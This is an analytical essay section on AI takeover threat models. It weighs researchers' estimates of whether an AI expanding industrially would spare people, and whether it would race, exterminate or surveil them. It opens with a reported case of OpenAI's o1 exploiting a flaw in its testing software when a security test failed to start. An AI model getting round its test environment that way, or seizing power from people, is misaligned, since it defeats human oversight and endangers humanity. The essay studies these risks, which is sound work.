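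His example of persistence is OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. During a security test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing software and used it to get the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would want ever more energy, because the task had an end and o1 finished it.

Greenblatt allows that an AI might not want to grow quickly, perhaps because it dislikes change. But if several AIs shared power, any one that wanted to expand would do so unless the others made a deal with it or fought it. An early end to growth would therefore require every powerful AI to hold back, by choice or by force. They would also have to do so soon, because a nuclear-powered economy that doubled every year would produce enough waste heat to warm the world by 6°C in about nine years.

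### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that kept growing could still keep people alive. If it were trying to gain as many resources as possible, it would lose some mainly through delay, because distant galaxies are slowly moving out of reach as the universe expands. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under one billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

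The AI could keep people alive in shelters even if it let the oceans boil. In a discussion of his estimates, Greenblatt suggested that the AI could grow at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people in, and then carry on, upgrading the shelters as conditions outside got worse. The AI's own industry would then provide the growing support that sealed shelters need as the disruption escalates.

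A rough calculation supports the idea that the delay would be short. Growing food under lamps for eight billion people, at 10 kW each, would take about four times the energy the world uses today. If E is the energy the AI economy has, D is the part it gives up and T is its doubling time, and everything else goes into growth, the delay is

T · log₂[E/(E − D)]

The delay comes to about three weeks for an economy a hundred times today's size that doubles every year, or two days if the economy is a thousand times today's size. The calculation leaves out the work of building the shelters and moving people into them. To finish within a month, the AI would have to house about 270 million people a day, so a delay of several months seems more realistic.

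Yudkowsky's estimate is very similar. The Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the sun with collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault's ability to afford it is no reason to expect him to pay.

Leaving a gap in the solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would come far too late to save farming unless the AI also limited its waste heat, which could make the Earth unlivable more than thirty doublings before an economy used all of the sun's output. An AI that cared about people would have to act within the first ten or so doublings, when shelters or restraint would take the largest share of its resources.

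Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* He considered climate damage from rapid industrialisation both more plausible and much more important than collectors around the sun. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year.

### Would an AI care enough to pay?

The two sides nearly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing people, so their estimates of extinction differ mainly because they disagree about what an AI would want. Greenblatt thinks an AI might want people alive because it cares about them slightly, or because others who care about them, such as aliens it expects to meet later, might compensate it for sparing them. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive of this kind, and a 20% chance that a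 small motive wouldn't be enough.

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

This gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then allows for the chance that the AI cares a good deal more, or doesn't want to grow quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He also estimates the deaths from other causes, always assuming that a takeover has happened:

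| Cause | Deaths of many people | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance | 15% chance |
| An AI that wants people dead or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance | 4% chance |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% chance |
| All causes together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% chance |

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he counts only extinctions within 300 years of an AI takeover. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people, but he later lowered this to about 20%.

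The result depends heavily on the 85% figure, and nobody has a way to measure that probability today. A reader who found the reasoning sensible replied that they couldn't put the chance that an AI would care even slightly above 10–15%. With 15% in place of 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%, and industrial expansion would kill most or all people in the majority of takeovers.

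Soares and Yudkowsky think that even if an AI did care slightly about people, it wouldn't help much. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. An AI that liked having humans around might edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might still remove the parasites. It might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity to end. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever.

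This is a strong argument that the future would go badly, but a weaker one that everybody would die. In several of Soares and Yudkowsky's examples, people are still alive, although confined or manipulated. They say that these are illustrations and that they don't expect an AI to get even that close. In If Anyone Builds It's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they predict that it would consume the Earth for resources. They don't claim to be certain, and they compare the book's title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

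Christiano thinks they are far too confident about how an AI's mind would work. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies would spend much more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in or treating fictional characters well. Preferences form in messy ways, so he finds it hard to be sure that an AI wouldn't care about its creators at all. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

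Soares replied that he thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something like humans. He expected it to build an optimised imitation of them, an outcome he would still count as killing us. His essay argues that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Impatient AIs and AIs in a race

A small motive to save people might not be enough if the AI were in a hurry. Greenblatt's threshold, a loss of one part in a million from a month's delay, is very low by human standards. Someone who valued next year's income 1% less than this year's would lose about 0.08% of its value by waiting a month, which is 800 times the threshold. An AI could be more patient than almost any company or government and still be too impatient to save people if its motive were very small. Greenblatt adds that an impatient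 AI would have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be more willing to make deals with people, so a takeover would be less likely.

In a race between AIs, one that paused could also fall too far behind. If two AI economies started at the same size, one that paused for a month would end up about 6% smaller than its rival if both doubled every year, and half the size if both doubled every month. Even a few days' delay could determine which AI gets the available resources, though it would barely reduce the total that all the AIs can eventually get. Christiano considered conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

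Soares doubted there would be long fights over resources, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, that AI would have time to wait for people to reach shelter, and his argument that people would go extinct would depend even more on the AI not caring about them.

The third way a small motive can fail is neglect. People and organisations are bad at carrying out very low priorities that need very few resources and have nothing to do with their other work. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle them better, and considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

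### Would people fight back?

Greenblatt's estimates give substantial probability to outcomes in which a large share of humanity dies and the rest survive. Levin, who published a critique of the estimates in 2026, thinks this is unlikely because people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight desperately. Levin expects that either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat.

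He estimates a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover does happen, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The two sets of figures fit together if takeovers make up the first two groups and the middle group loses half its people on average:

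(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

Levin also argues that societies limit damage until their defences fail, and then suffer heavy damage all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds. Food production in the lag model similarly shows few signs of trouble until the adaptation lag reaches the tolerance.

The same pattern makes it hard to fight back in time. Waste heat wouldn't match today's greenhouse heating until the AI economy used about seventy times as much energy as humanity does now. If its energy use doubled every year, it would have matched humanity's current use about six years earlier. By the time the oceans were close to boiling, it would be using thousands of times as much. People would have to act when they saw new factories and power stations, while many might still be getting richer from the growth.

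Levin's objection is strongest for a slow takeover, in which people still have armies and power grids when the danger becomes obvious. It is weaker for a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, in which the AIs already have effectively all power. People might still want to fight but couldn't do serious harm, so the AI would have little reason to exterminate them and could leave them to face the heat.

Soares gives a different reason for extermination, which is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. One reply to his essay was that an AI could assign several AI police officers to every person and still use few of its resources. Constant surveillance would stop people from building a rival AI, but also from organising their own response to a changing climate.

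### Does anyone rely on adaptability alone?

RAND's starting hypothesis comes closest to relying on adaptability alone, though the team found a possible exception in long-lived gases. The forecasting teams that pointed to the Sahara and to remote villages also assumed that an AI would leave those places alone because it had no reason to go there. Greenblatt and Christiano rely on the AI's motives, while Levin relies on people winning early.

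Two speakers in the public debate about AI risk argued more generally that surviving existential threats makes a civilisation more resilient, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' statements into chains of reasoning. That may be true of the survivors, but we can't infer from it how many civilisations fail.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, since people live in many different places and some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why those advantages would fail. They also distinguish extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human control, either of which could leave people alive.

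The argument from industrial expansion can meet this standard if growth continues for long enough, because neither remoteness nor adapting at a fixed speed protects people for long against damage that keeps doubling. Conditions might also change direction. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* suggests that an AI might cool the Earth close to absolute zero to make its computers more efficient, which would leave people who had spent years adapting to heat unprepared for the cold.
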